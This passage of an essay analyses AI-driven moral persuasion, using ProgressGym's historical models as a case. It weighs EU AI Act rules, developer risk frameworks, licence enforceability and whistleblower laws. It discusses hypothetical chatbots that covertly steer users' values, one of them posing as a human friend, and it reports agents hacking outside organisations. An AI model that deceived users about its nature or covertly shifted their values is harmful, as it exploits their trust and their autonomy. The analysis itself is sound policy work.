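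Her account also applies to people who obstruct change. According to *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, AI systems should neither cause value change illegitimately nor prevent legitimate change. An assistant that kept steering its users back to the opinions they already held could fail this standard without trying to persuade them of anything.

### Should the outcome decide?

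Someone might object that results matter more than methods. If a deceptive pamphlet had ended slavery twenty years earlier, it would have spared a great many people from being bought and sold, and complaining about the deception would seem petty. Ammann admits that her test has a similar drawback, since it would normally rule out pressing a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful.

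It is hard to decide which outcomes are good, because a change in values also changes the standard by which a person judges the change. Bob, who becomes a conspiracy theorist in Carroll and colleagues' example, would judge that outcome differently before and after the change.

Persuaders also judge their own causes poorly. Many defenders of slavery sincerely thought they were protecting a moral order, so a rule that allowed manipulation for good ends would have allowed them to manipulate people too. Persuaders can also be wrong about the consequences, as Chinese officials were about their environmental lessons.

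A careful consequentialist can accept all this and still support a rule against manipulation, reasoning that people who make exceptions for themselves usually do more harm than good. The two sides would then disagree about practical safeguards mainly in rare cases where a deception would do much good and little harm.

### One chatbot in two versions

Suppose an animal charity runs a chatbot that starts by telling users that it is an AI, that the charity pays for it, and that its purpose is to persuade them to stop eating meat. In a second version, the same model poses as a woman called Anna who meets people in an online cookery group, chats with them for weeks, and gradually brings up how farms treat pigs. Both versions use the same facts and arguments.

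| Test | Labelled chatbot | "Anna" |
|---|---|---|
| Bypasses reasoning? | Mostly not, if users have time to check its claims | Partly: the arguments are real, but users believe them because they trust a friend |
| Hides its source or aim? | No | Yes, both |
| Exploits a weakness? | Not unless it plays on a particular user's fears | Yes, if it relies on loneliness or a wish for approval |
| Prevents later revision? | No, users can leave and hear the other side | It makes revision harder, because disagreeing may cost them a friend |

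The labelled version passes fairly easily, but how it argues still matters. In the *Levers* experiments, the most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims, and a good many were wrong. A user who hears twenty statistics about farming in nine minutes can't check them all, so the claims need to be accurate even when the labelling is good.

Anna clearly fails on hiding, and probably on exploiting weakness. But if both versions persuade the same number of people to give up meat, a simple outcome test gives them the same result. To distinguish them, the test would have to include side effects, such as users' hurt when they learn that Anna never existed and their suspicion of the next stranger who is kind to them.

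Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, gives a reason to treat friendship as a special case. He argues that the law should prohibit undisclosed promotion in conversations that imitate a relationship, because such promotion removes the boundary between a sales pitch and intimacy. His concern is commercial, but a moral message would raise the same problem, because users would be wrong about what kind of conversation they were having even if everything Anna told them about pigs was true.

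### What the EU's AI Act forbids

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI outright. Article 5(1)(a) has four conditions, and all of them must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour substantially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
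4. That decision causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A company can break the rule by manipulating people unintentionally. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

In its February 2025 guidelines on the ban, the European Commission excludes lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives relevant and accurate information and leaves people free to weigh it up. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. The Commission also tells authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

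The condition about harm limits the ban most. Significant harm means a serious effect on someone's physical or psychological health, or on their financial and economic interests. The guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. It falls outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. The European ban therefore depends on both the method and its outcome, and doesn't cover manipulation that causes no significant harm.

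Anna would probably pass as well. Posing as a human friend is a deceptive technique, and some users would make food choices they wouldn't otherwise have made. But giving up meat is not normally a significant harm. The answer could change if Anna encouraged someone with an eating disorder to cut out more and more foods.

Another part of the Act would still be a problem for her. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This rule has no harm threshold, but it doesn't require a chatbot to disclose who pays for it or which opinions it promotes. A charity could therefore comply by labelling Anna as an AI companion, without disclosing that Anna promotes its views about pigs.

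The Act's exemptions give openly released tools only limited protection. The Act exempts AI systems and models that exist solely for scientific research, and the guidelines specifically allow research into how people respond to deceptive stimuli. ProgressGym's historical models would probably qualify while researchers used them to study the past. Someone who turned them into a manipulative product for European users could not rely on this exemption, and the exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited practices.

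### A slow shift with no identifiable victim

Suppose an assistant has 10 million European users and its answers lean slightly towards obedience. After three years, it has led 2% of those users, or 200,000 people, to think that protesting against the government is wrong. A well-designed experiment could estimate that number, but it couldn't show which users had changed because of the assistant and which would have changed anyway.

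Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the authorities, even if there is no known victim. The ban covers harm to groups and harm that is likely but hasn't happened yet. Problems arise when an authority tries to apply the conditions.

It would first have to show that the assistant used a forbidden technique. The guidelines describe subliminal techniques as ones that leave people unaware of an influence or of its effect on their decisions, opinions or values. That description could arguably include a hidden slant, but most of the examples are images and sounds that people can't consciously perceive, whereas the assistant's users can read every word. If its answers are true, they are also hard to call deceptive.

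Under Article 5, a change in someone's beliefs matters only if it leads to a decision, and a minor influence is not enough. Authorities normally consider how a technique would affect an average member of the group, whose views hardly change in this case.

The requirement to show harm is the largest obstacle. Staying at home on the day of a protest doesn't injure anyone or cost them money. The guidelines tell authorities to consider how many people a practice affects, how long the harm lasts, whether it is reversible, and indirect effects on society. Value lock-in would be serious by all of these measures. But the guidelines also require the effect on individuals to be "material and significant in each case", so a very large number of tiny harms probably doesn't qualify.

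The ban would apply much more easily to an AI version of RTLM, the Rwandan radio station, because the guidelines list incitement to violence against minorities as an example of significant harm. Most of the moral changes someone might try to engineer are less extreme than such incitement but go further than a slight slant towards obedience, and Article 5 covers few of them.

Children have somewhat more protection. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It doesn't require proof that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The guidelines list shaping children's values and beliefs among the dangers. A slanted chatbot in every classroom could fall under this rule, but only if it was likely to cause significant harm. If a ministry of education ran it, the member state's law would determine whether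 the ministry could be fined.

The EU's Digital Services Act is better suited to slow changes. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess the risks their services create for society, including risks from recommender systems and deliberate manipulation. These duties apply even if no one has identified a victim, but they may not cover an independent chatbot because they are limited to platforms and search engines.

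### Enforcement so far

The bans took effect in February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them did not apply until 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office now handles systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and those built into very large platforms. National authorities handle most of the rest, which would usually include a manipulative app that a small company built on someone else's open-weights model. Many countries have been slow to prepare. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

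The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, links the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic with incidents in which their AI agents hacked outside organisations. No publicly reported case appears to have relied on the ban on manipulation.

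With so little experience, the Commission has left the ban unchanged. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) found that most of the member states consulted saw no need to change the list of prohibited practices yet. The Commission also considered a suggestion to ban AI-generated personas in political messaging, but concluded that the practice didn't appear to meet the threshold for prohibition. So the campaigns described earlier don't break Article 5 just by using fake journalists and activists.

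The Commission plans to keep monitoring AI companions. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report by the European consumer organisation BEUC and a law clinic at Sciences Po, tested Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI. It concluded that Article 5 is of limited use against such products because nobody has defined the forbidden practices precisely enough.

### What AI developers treat as a risk

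Some AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they will take if a model has them. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, included persuasion. The highest risk level for persuasion, "Critical", described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. No chatbot in the experiments described earlier came close to that level.

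In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*, explaining that the framework covers only severe harms and that persuasion doesn't meet the criteria. The revised framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI will track a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible.

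A slow change in a population's values would poorly fit several of these criteria. It is hard to measure, and it might be disastrous without killing anyone or costing much money. It could become irreversible, but by the time anyone could show that, it would be too late to take precautions.

OpenAI now deals with persuasion in other ways. Its Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and the company limits the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying and investigates misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that society has to provide much of the response to persuasive AI, but he doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from testing its models for persuasiveness. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, separately objected that the new framework no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). This matters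 because fine-tuning is an obvious way to make a model more persuasive or give it a moral slant.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. European law requires providers of the most advanced models to address large-scale risks, and the European Commission lists harmful manipulation among them, alongside cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Providers can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice or by other means. OpenAI therefore still has this duty in Europe, even though it dropped persuasion from its own framework.

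However, tests of what a model can do will miss part of the danger, because they can measure how far a model moves someone in a conversation but not how many people it will reach, which Tappin argues usually matters more. A very persuasive chatbot with few users is therefore more likely to cross a threshold than a popular assistant with a slight slant, even if the assistant has a larger effect on public opinion.

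OpenAI's limits on political campaigning also depend on its ability to block users' access to its models. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't block access, so it has to put any such limits in the licence.

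## What licence terms can prevent

ProgressGym's licence forbids almost nothing. Some other licences ban deception or military use, but people often drop these bans when they copy and adapt the models, and courts may not enforce them.

### What CC-BY 4.0 allows

ProgressGym is released under Creative Commons' *Attribution 4.0 International (CC BY 4.0)* licence. According to the licence's official summary, anyone may copy, share and adapt the material "for any purpose, even commercially". Users must credit the source, link to the licence and say whether they changed anything. They must not imply that the ProgressGym team endorses them.

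The duty to give credit applies when someone shares the material. A campaign could run a historical model on its own computers and publish only the resulting text. It would not be sharing the model or the dataset, so it would probably owe no credit and could hide what it was doing without breaching the licence.

The ProgressGym team can't withdraw its permission from someone who follows the terms. Creative Commons warns licensors that its licences are irrevocable. This protects honest users, such as a historian who has spent two years working with the dataset, but it also protects propagandists. The team could take down its files or release a new version on stricter terms, but anyone with the old version could keep using and sharing it. The licence also stops people who share the original material from adding restrictions, so another website couldn't host the dataset and ban its use for propaganda.

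Even the duty to give credit may not cover the whole dataset. A Creative Commons licence applies only where copyright or a similar right exists, and many of the texts are too old to be protected. Qiu and colleagues note that everything they took from Project Gutenberg, one of their four sources, is in the public domain, so anyone can copy those texts without permission.

CC-BY therefore does not restrict propaganda. A ministry could adapt one of the models to make citizens more obedient and still comply fully with the licence by crediting the ProgressGym team when it published the adapted model.

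### Licences that forbid particular uses

A use restriction is a clause that forbids use for stated purposes. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) combine free access to a model with a list of such clauses. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) quotes one such licence, for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The licence forbids spreading "verifiably false information and/or content with the purpose of harming others". It also forbids exploiting a group's vulnerabilities, such as its members' age, to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm.

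Meta attaches an acceptable use policy to its Llama models. The Llama 2 policy forbids harassment, incitement to violence and "impersonating another individual without consent, authorization, or legal right". The Llama 3 policy bans military uses, according to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore.

The Stable Diffusion clause on false information would fit the story about Zelensky's villa quite well, because the story was false and the people who made it up meant to harm him. Neither clause would cover an assistant that nudged its users towards obedience with true statements. The clause on vulnerable groups closely resembles the EU's ban and has the same main limit, which is that it applies only when harm is likely. A licence could forbid "manipulation" in general, but its drafters would first have to define the word.

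Developers also try to keep these restrictions in force when other people adapt a model. Google's terms for its Gemma models require anyone who shares Gemma, or a model derived from it, to give recipients a copy of the terms. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* that licences written for AI models commonly treat software similarly, letting programmers choose any licence for their own code but requiring them to include the model's original terms.

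ProgressGym's models are part of such a chain because they are versions of Llama 3, but the ethics statement doesn't mention Meta's terms. A licensor can grant only the rights it has, so a CC-BY label can't cancel any conditions Meta attached to Llama 3. But someone who read only the label wouldn't know about them.

### How restrictions get lost

Jewitt and colleagues collected the records of 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Of the 605,367 models in their count of licences, 19% had a licence written specifically for AI. This is the best available estimate of the share with use restrictions, although not every AI-specific licence contains them. About 63% had permissive licences like CC-BY, which require little more than crediting the creator.

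The team then searched GitHub, a website where programmers publish their code, for software that used any of 9,112 popular models. They checked that the code ran the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. They found 362,424 links between a model and a piece of software, and judged that 35.5% of them broke the model's licence. In 85% of these cases, a model with an AI-specific licence was used in software with a permissive one. Only 0.4% of the software that used models with AI-specific licences kept those licences' obligations.

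These figures show that the terms get lost, but not that anyone used a model for a forbidden purpose. They may also overstate how often people break the rules. The researchers found the software by searching code for model names, and a program that names a model often downloads it from its original page, where the terms still appear. Two older sets of rules, which ignore most AI-specific terms, flagged only 1.1% and 3.2% of the same links. Much of the problem is probably carelessness, since the programmers could have fixed 86% of the conflicts by choosing a different licence for their own software.

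Restrictions also weaken when people build new models from existing ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which studied 2 million models on Hugging Face, found that descendants tend to have looser licences than the models they came from, even where the original terms don't allow it. The paper suggests that pressure to be open influences developers more than fear of being sued.

A model's history can be hard to check. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face have declared training data. In *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, Yuskeselieva (2026) argues that when companies provide open models through cloud services, the legal duties still exist in theory but customers no longer see them.

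The best-known breach of a use restriction was deliberate. Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a tool called ChatBIT on one of Meta's early Llama models. According to The Japan Times (2024), two of the three institutions involved belonged to the army's leading research body. The researchers wanted the tool to process intelligence and inform operational decisions.

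The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* reports that Meta replied that military use broke its terms, but that it had limited control over a model anyone could download. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters that he didn't see how anyone could keep China out. The breach came to light because the researchers described their work in an academic paper, which a team running a covert influence campaign would be unlikely to do.

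### Whether a court would enforce them

Most licences rely on copyright. Copying a novel without permission is normally illegal, so the owner can allow copying on certain conditions and sue anyone who copies without meeting them, including people the owner has never dealt with. If copyright doesn't cover a model's weights, nobody needs permission to copy them, and the conditions become much harder to enforce.

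Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think US copyright law probably doesn't protect model weights. The US Copyright Office requires a human author with creative control over the work, but weights are billions of numbers that are set automatically during training. The law also excludes procedures and methods, and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning an input into an output.

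Courts protect compiled software, which, like a model's weights, is a mass of numbers that people can't read. Henderson and Lemley argue that the weights are different because nobody wrote them, whereas a machine produces compiled software from code that a person wrote. Copyright probably does protect the program that runs a model, but users can easily replace that program with another.

The Decoder reports that courts in Munich and London have reached opposite conclusions about whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it was trained on. Those cases concern the rights of authors and photographers, so they don't settle whether a developer owns the weights.

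Even if copyright protects the weights, a ban on propaganda might not count as a condition of the copyright licence. American courts have required a link between the broken condition and the rights that copyright protects, such as the right to make copies. Using a model for propaganda has no obvious link to copying it, so a developer might have to sue for breach of contract instead of copyright infringement.

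A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose a political consultancy downloads one of ProgressGym's historical models and uses it for something Meta forbids. If copyright protects the weights, Meta may be able to sue the consultancy directly. If it doesn't, Meta has a contract only with whoever accepted its terms when downloading Llama 3, and the consultancy never accepted them.

The result could also depend on the court. US copyright law sometimes overrides a contract that would recreate copyright protection where none exists, and federal appeals courts disagree about when. The Seventh Circuit has generally enforced such contracts, while the Second and Sixth have become more sceptical. Henderson and Lemley expect narrow bans on harmful uses to hold up better in court than bans on building rival models, because the narrow bans have less to do with copying and judges can see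 that they serve the public.

It is also unclear what a developer would get if it won. Meta gives Llama away, so it would struggle to show how much money a propaganda campaign had cost it. It could ask a court to order the campaign to stop, but an anonymous operator in another country could ignore the order. The people the campaign deceived would have even less chance of a remedy, since they aren't parties to the licence. American anti-hacking law doesn't help much either. Someone who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model hasn't broken into anything, because the developer gave them the whole model.

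AI companies have a reason not to sue, because many of them train their models on material from websites whose terms may forbid it, and a ruling that made such terms easier to enforce could hurt them. As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over a ban on harmful uses, although people were openly using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites involved in this, but as a public authority enforcing California law.

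Terms work much better when the model's developer controls access to it. In January 2024, OpenAI banned the maker of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a US presidential candidate, for breaking its usage policies. OpenAI could enforce those policies by closing an account, without going to court.

### What a licence can still do

Licences have some influence over companies with money and a reputation to protect. Such a company may obey a clause that a court might not enforce, because a long lawsuit would cost more than switching to another model. Its lawyers may also refuse to approve a use that the licence plainly forbids.

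However, even large companies don't always follow simple rules. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* says that the coding company Cursor launched a product in 2026 without crediting the Chinese model behind it, and that the Japanese company Rakuten deleted the licence file from a model it had built on. If these accounts are right, both companies failed to meet the kind of obligation that CC-BY imposes, which is far easier to comply with than a use restriction.

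A use restriction can also give a hosting site a reason to remove a model. If someone uploaded a version of Llama trained to impersonate a politician, Meta could point to a specific clause in its policy. The site could remove it without waiting for a court to decide whether the clause was enforceable. But removing one copy doesn't remove the others. In 2023, Meta sent copyright notices to get unofficial copies of its first Llama model taken down. It gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices.

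The third benefit is that a licence states a norm. Henderson and Lemley cite research showing that people feel they should keep to a contract even when the law wouldn't enforce it. AI researchers seem to take such terms seriously. One reportedly left Google because the company had trained a model on output from ChatGPT, which OpenAI's terms restrict. A clause against covert persuasion would at least make it harder for a user to claim that the developers had no objection.

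Legislators can also require particular licence terms. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain developers to put hidden markers in AI-generated content to make it traceable. These developers must also require anyone who licenses their system to keep this feature, and revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that someone has disabled it. That could make covert propaganda easier to trace. But revoking the licence doesn't delete a downloaded model, and Henderson and Lemley expect the rule to depend largely on goodwill. They prefer laws that ban harmful uses directly, because such laws apply to everyone and come from a public process.

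### Which users a licence would stop

A licence would do little to deter a state agency. The agency can work in secret, a foreign court has little power over it, and its own government is unlikely to punish it for breaking an American company's terms. ChatBIT's developers used Llama despite Meta's ban on military use. A stricter licence for ProgressGym would probably have no more effect on an agency like theirs.

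A licence is somewhat easier to enforce against a contractor, especially one with offices, customers or bank accounts in a country where the developer can sue. The French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites had more to lose from a lawsuit than the lone operator in Bangladesh. But a contractor can often avoid the licence by choosing another model, since ordinary open-weights models already seem to serve some campaigns well enough. The Chinese Kimi models, for example, come with a modified version of the MIT licence, according to the law firm Reed Smith, and the standard version contains no use restrictions.

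Use restrictions are most likely to deter a political consultancy, because it has a registered name, clients who dislike scandal and rivals who would expose a violation. A clear ban on posing as a real voter, for instance, might persuade its lawyers to rule out a particular model, but the consultancy could still run the same campaign with a different one. ProgressGym's historical models are harder to replace than an ordinary chatbot, so restricting them might have more effect, but they would also be less useful to a campaign.

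Academics would probably obey a licence restriction even without the threat of a lawsuit, so a badly written one can deter legitimate research. Llama 3.2's terms forbid users from removing safety measures and make no exception for researchers acting in good faith. Henderson and Lemley warn that such clauses can discourage safety research without stopping people who mean harm. A ban on manipulative uses of ProgressGym could likewise deter a psychologist who wanted to test whether its models can change anyone's values, so it would need an explicit exception for such experiments.

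## What whistleblowing pledges can reveal

ProgressGym's licence barely restricts misuse, so the team's pledge to work with other researchers on whistleblowing matters more. The pledge could help reveal misuse and might deter people who fear exposure, but it can't stop anyone from using the files.

### Insiders and outsiders

A whistleblower is usually an insider who discovers wrongdoing at work and reports it, but people also use the word for outsiders who notice something wrong and say so publicly. Qiu and colleagues don't specify which they mean. Their reference to the research community suggests outsiders, such as academics who come across a suspicious campaign.

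An employee of a propaganda firm can copy its contracts and instructions, but may lose their job or be sued for it. A researcher outside the firm risks much less but generally sees only what the firm publishes. A whistleblowing pledge therefore needs a way to find misuse if it relies on outsiders, and a way to protect insiders if it relies on them, but ProgressGym's pledge provides neither.

Members of the ProgressGym team could become insiders with misuse to report. The project's funders include the National Natural Science Foundation of China and Beijing's science and technology commission. Nothing suggests that either has misused the work. But if a Chinese state agency did, researchers in Beijing who reported it would be accusing part of the state that funds them, which would be far riskier than accusing a foreign consultancy.

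### What the team can see after a download

Anyone can download ProgressGym's code, data and models without giving a reason. The models run on the user's own computer and send nothing back to the team. Download counts don't show whether a user is a historian or a propaganda agency, and they miss any copies that users pass on.

The team would therefore have to recognise misuse from its results. Suppose a ministry used the historical models to study which arguments for obedience had won support, then had civil servants write speeches using those arguments. Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would find nothing, because people would have written every word.

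Identifying the model behind a campaign is hard even when the campaign publishes its output, as with the pro-Russian French websites. ProgressGym's models would be especially hard to tell apart from the ordinary Llama 3 models they came from. Unless the users revealed the model by mistake or to boast, as happened with the paper that revealed ChatBIT, the ProgressGym team would probably need an insider to learn that its models had been used.

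### Cambridge Analytica

The best-known insider in this field is Christopher Wylie, who worked for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica until 2014. That year, the firm obtained Facebook data to predict voters' personalities and tailor messages to them. Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic, had collected the data through a personality quiz. About 270,000 people took the quiz, which also gathered information about their friends. Facebook later estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people.

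The Guardian reported on the data collection in December 2015, and Facebook told the firm to delete the data. Few people paid attention until March 2018, when Wylie went public in the Observer and the New York Times with emails, invoices, contracts and bank transfer records. This was nearly four years after the collection began and well after the 2016 US election. Within two months, Cambridge Analytica announced that it was closing. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law.

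Wylie's documents showed that Cambridge Analytica had taken the data, but not that its profiling changed any votes. After examining the firm's records, Britain's Information Commissioner reported in 2020 that its methods were mostly standard and that some of its staff had doubted their accuracy. Her investigation covered data protection and did not test persuasion. Still, personal information added very little in the *Levers* experiments, so there is little reason to assume that the firm's cruder profiles achieved much.

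John Rust, who was outside Kogan's project, ran the Cambridge centre that had pioneered this kind of prediction from Facebook data. He has said that he also complained to the university about the project, years before Wylie spoke out. ProgressGym's pledge addresses a similar situation, in which researchers see someone else exploiting their methods. The public learned nothing from Rust's complaint because it stayed within the university.

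### Sophie Zhang

Sophie Zhang, a data scientist at Facebook, found that political leaders were using fake engagement to look more popular or to harass opponents. In Honduras, someone who managed the president's page also controlled hundreds of pages that posed as ordinary people and praised the president. Zhang reported this internally in 2018. Facebook took almost a year to remove the network and more than a year to act on a similar operation linked to Azerbaijan's ruling party.

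Facebook dismissed Zhang in September 2020. She refused about $64,000 in severance because the terms would have barred her from criticising the company. She also wrote a long farewell memo, which BuzzFeed News obtained. In April 2021, she gave the Guardian a much fuller account, supported by internal records. Facebook disputed her description of its priorities. She later gave evidence to the British Parliament, but Facebook faced no penalty comparable to the one over Cambridge Analytica.

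An outsider could have noticed that the president's supporters looked odd, but Zhang could see that the same person controlled their pages and could show how long her employer had known.

### The Social Design Agency files

The Social Design Agency is a Moscow company behind Doppelganger, a campaign that copied websites such as Der Spiegel's and Le Monde's and filled the copies with false stories. Outside researchers exposed the fake sites in September 2022. The company's internal files reached journalists two years later, from a source who has not been publicly identified. They included plans, forgeries and progress reports. In one report, the company claimed nearly 34 million comments in the first four months of 2024.

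The European Union and the United States had already imposed sanctions on the company, and American authorities had seized 32 of the campaign's web domains shortly before newspapers published the files, but the campaign continued.

Thomas Rid, who studies disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, concluded from the files that the company exaggerated its success to its Russian sponsors. The company also used Western news reports about Doppelganger as evidence that the campaign was working. Exposure can therefore help a propaganda contractor get more funding, especially when journalists repeat its claims about its reach.

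The files, like the GoLaxy documents described earlier, were much better evidence of what the company did and intended than of what its audience came to believe.

### The cost of speaking up

No known disclosure has yet concerned an AI system built to change people's values, but employees of AI companies have described strong pressure to keep quiet about other risks. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

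Going to court can be slow. According to *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, xAI fired Devin Kim in September 2025, days before he was due to present safety findings to its leaders. He sued in June 2026.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects some employees of AI developers who report a "catastrophic risk". The statute, as published by FindLaw, defines this as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

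A chatbot that gradually made millions of people more obedient would meet none of these conditions. Even an AI version of Rwanda's RTLM, which could contribute to thousands of deaths, might not qualify if people were directing it.

The protection for reporting catastrophic risks covers only employees who deal with the risk of serious safety incidents, but any employee is protected when reporting a violation of the law, including a developer's false statements about how it manages catastrophic risks. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that neither rule protects contractors and that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though a whistleblower can also sue for damages. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts of the law were broader.

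SB 53 applies only to developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, far more than Meta used for the Llama 3 models that ProgressGym adapted. A university employee in California could still use the state's general whistleblower law to report illegal conduct, but covert persuasion is often legal.

### The EU's rules

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has protected people from retaliation for reporting violations of the AI Act. It covers employees, contractors and suppliers, but some member states may be slow to apply it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. AIWI, a non-profit that advises staff at AI companies, says the protection applies only to people whose contracts fall under EU law.

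Whistleblowers can write anonymously to the European Commission's AI Office if they have a professional connection to a company it supervises, according to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Office confirms receipt within seven working days, decides within 14 whether it can handle the case, and reports on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

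The recipient, the AI Office, also has the power to demand documents, obtain access to general-purpose models and order changes, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). An academic team that received the same report could do little more than investigate and publish it.

But the protection covers only reports of breaches of the Act. Someone who reported a slight slant in a popular assistant might not be protected, because the slant would probably not break the ban on manipulation. The research exemption also leaves most academic projects outside these rules.

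CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes a complaint tool open to any person or organisation, including outsiders such as the ProgressGym team. But the tool accepts only cases under the AI Office's exclusive authority, which would usually rule out a small firm's app built on someone else's open-weights model.

### The proposed American law

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specific to AI companies. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI, or an employer's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Someone fired for reporting could get their job back, with double their lost pay.

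Senators offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026, but Congress had not passed them by August, when Sayidali and colleagues wrote. Twenty-two groups have endorsed the original bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office.

The bill doesn't mention influence on values. An employee might argue that a secret campaign run by a foreign state endangered national security, but would have trouble fitting a company's slow moral influence into any of the bill's categories. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) also object to the requirement that the employer failed to respond "appropriately". A company could answer a serious warning with a token review and then claim that the employee had no protection.

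The bill covers only people paid by an employer. A paid university researcher could qualify, but an unpaid academic who tested a company's model would not. The bill also would not protect anyone for going to the press, which is how the public learned about Cambridge Analytica.

A separate proposal may suit covert persuasion better. *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), from Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's office, describes a bill, introduced in October, to protect and reward employees who report violations of consumer protection or antitrust law to the FTC. If a company lied to customers about who had paid to slant its chatbot, an employee might be able to report this as consumer deception without showing that it endangered public safety.

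| Law | Gradual influence on values | Academic projects | Staff of foreign contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not a catastrophic risk | Only those that train extremely large models | Not covered |
| EU rules | Only if it violates the AI Act | Mostly exempt while used for research | Covered only if EU law governs their contracts |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed by August 2026) | Only if it breaks federal law or creates a specific danger | Paid staff may qualify | Text doesn't address work abroad |

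The laws in the table leave a serious gap in covering influence campaigns, which often rely on foreign contractors. None of these laws would have protected, in practice, an employee of the Social Design Agency who copied its files in Moscow.

### What a testable pledge would contain

Nobody could show that the ProgressGym team had broken its pledge, because the pledge sets no standard for keeping it. A better pledge would let an outsider check after a year whether the team had done what it promised.

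| Element | ProgressGym's pledge | A testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | "The research community" | A named person outside the team, with a contact address |
| Trigger | "Potential misuse" of the dataset | Evidence that someone used the data, models or code to influence the public covertly |
| Protection | None | Anonymous reporting and access to a lawyer |
| Deadline | None | A reply within seven working days and a decision within three months |
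| Public record | None | A yearly count of reports and the action taken on them |

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and update the company's board every quarter. LawAI considers the board updates especially important because they provide a check on the channel. A university project has no such board, but it could send these updates to an ethics committee at another institution.

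The trigger is the hardest part of a pledge to write. A trigger that includes the word "covertly" would cover a campaign that hid its sponsor, but not a government that openly used the models to design school lessons. Adding "or to reduce people's ability to revise their values" would cover more cases, but honest reviewers might disagree about which ones. The team could publish a few worked examples to make decisions more predictable.

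The team also couldn't promise a whistleblower legal protection, but it could agree not to reveal names without consent and pay for early legal advice. That advice would be a modest expense for a research grant, and it could be decisive for someone whose employer has much better lawyers.

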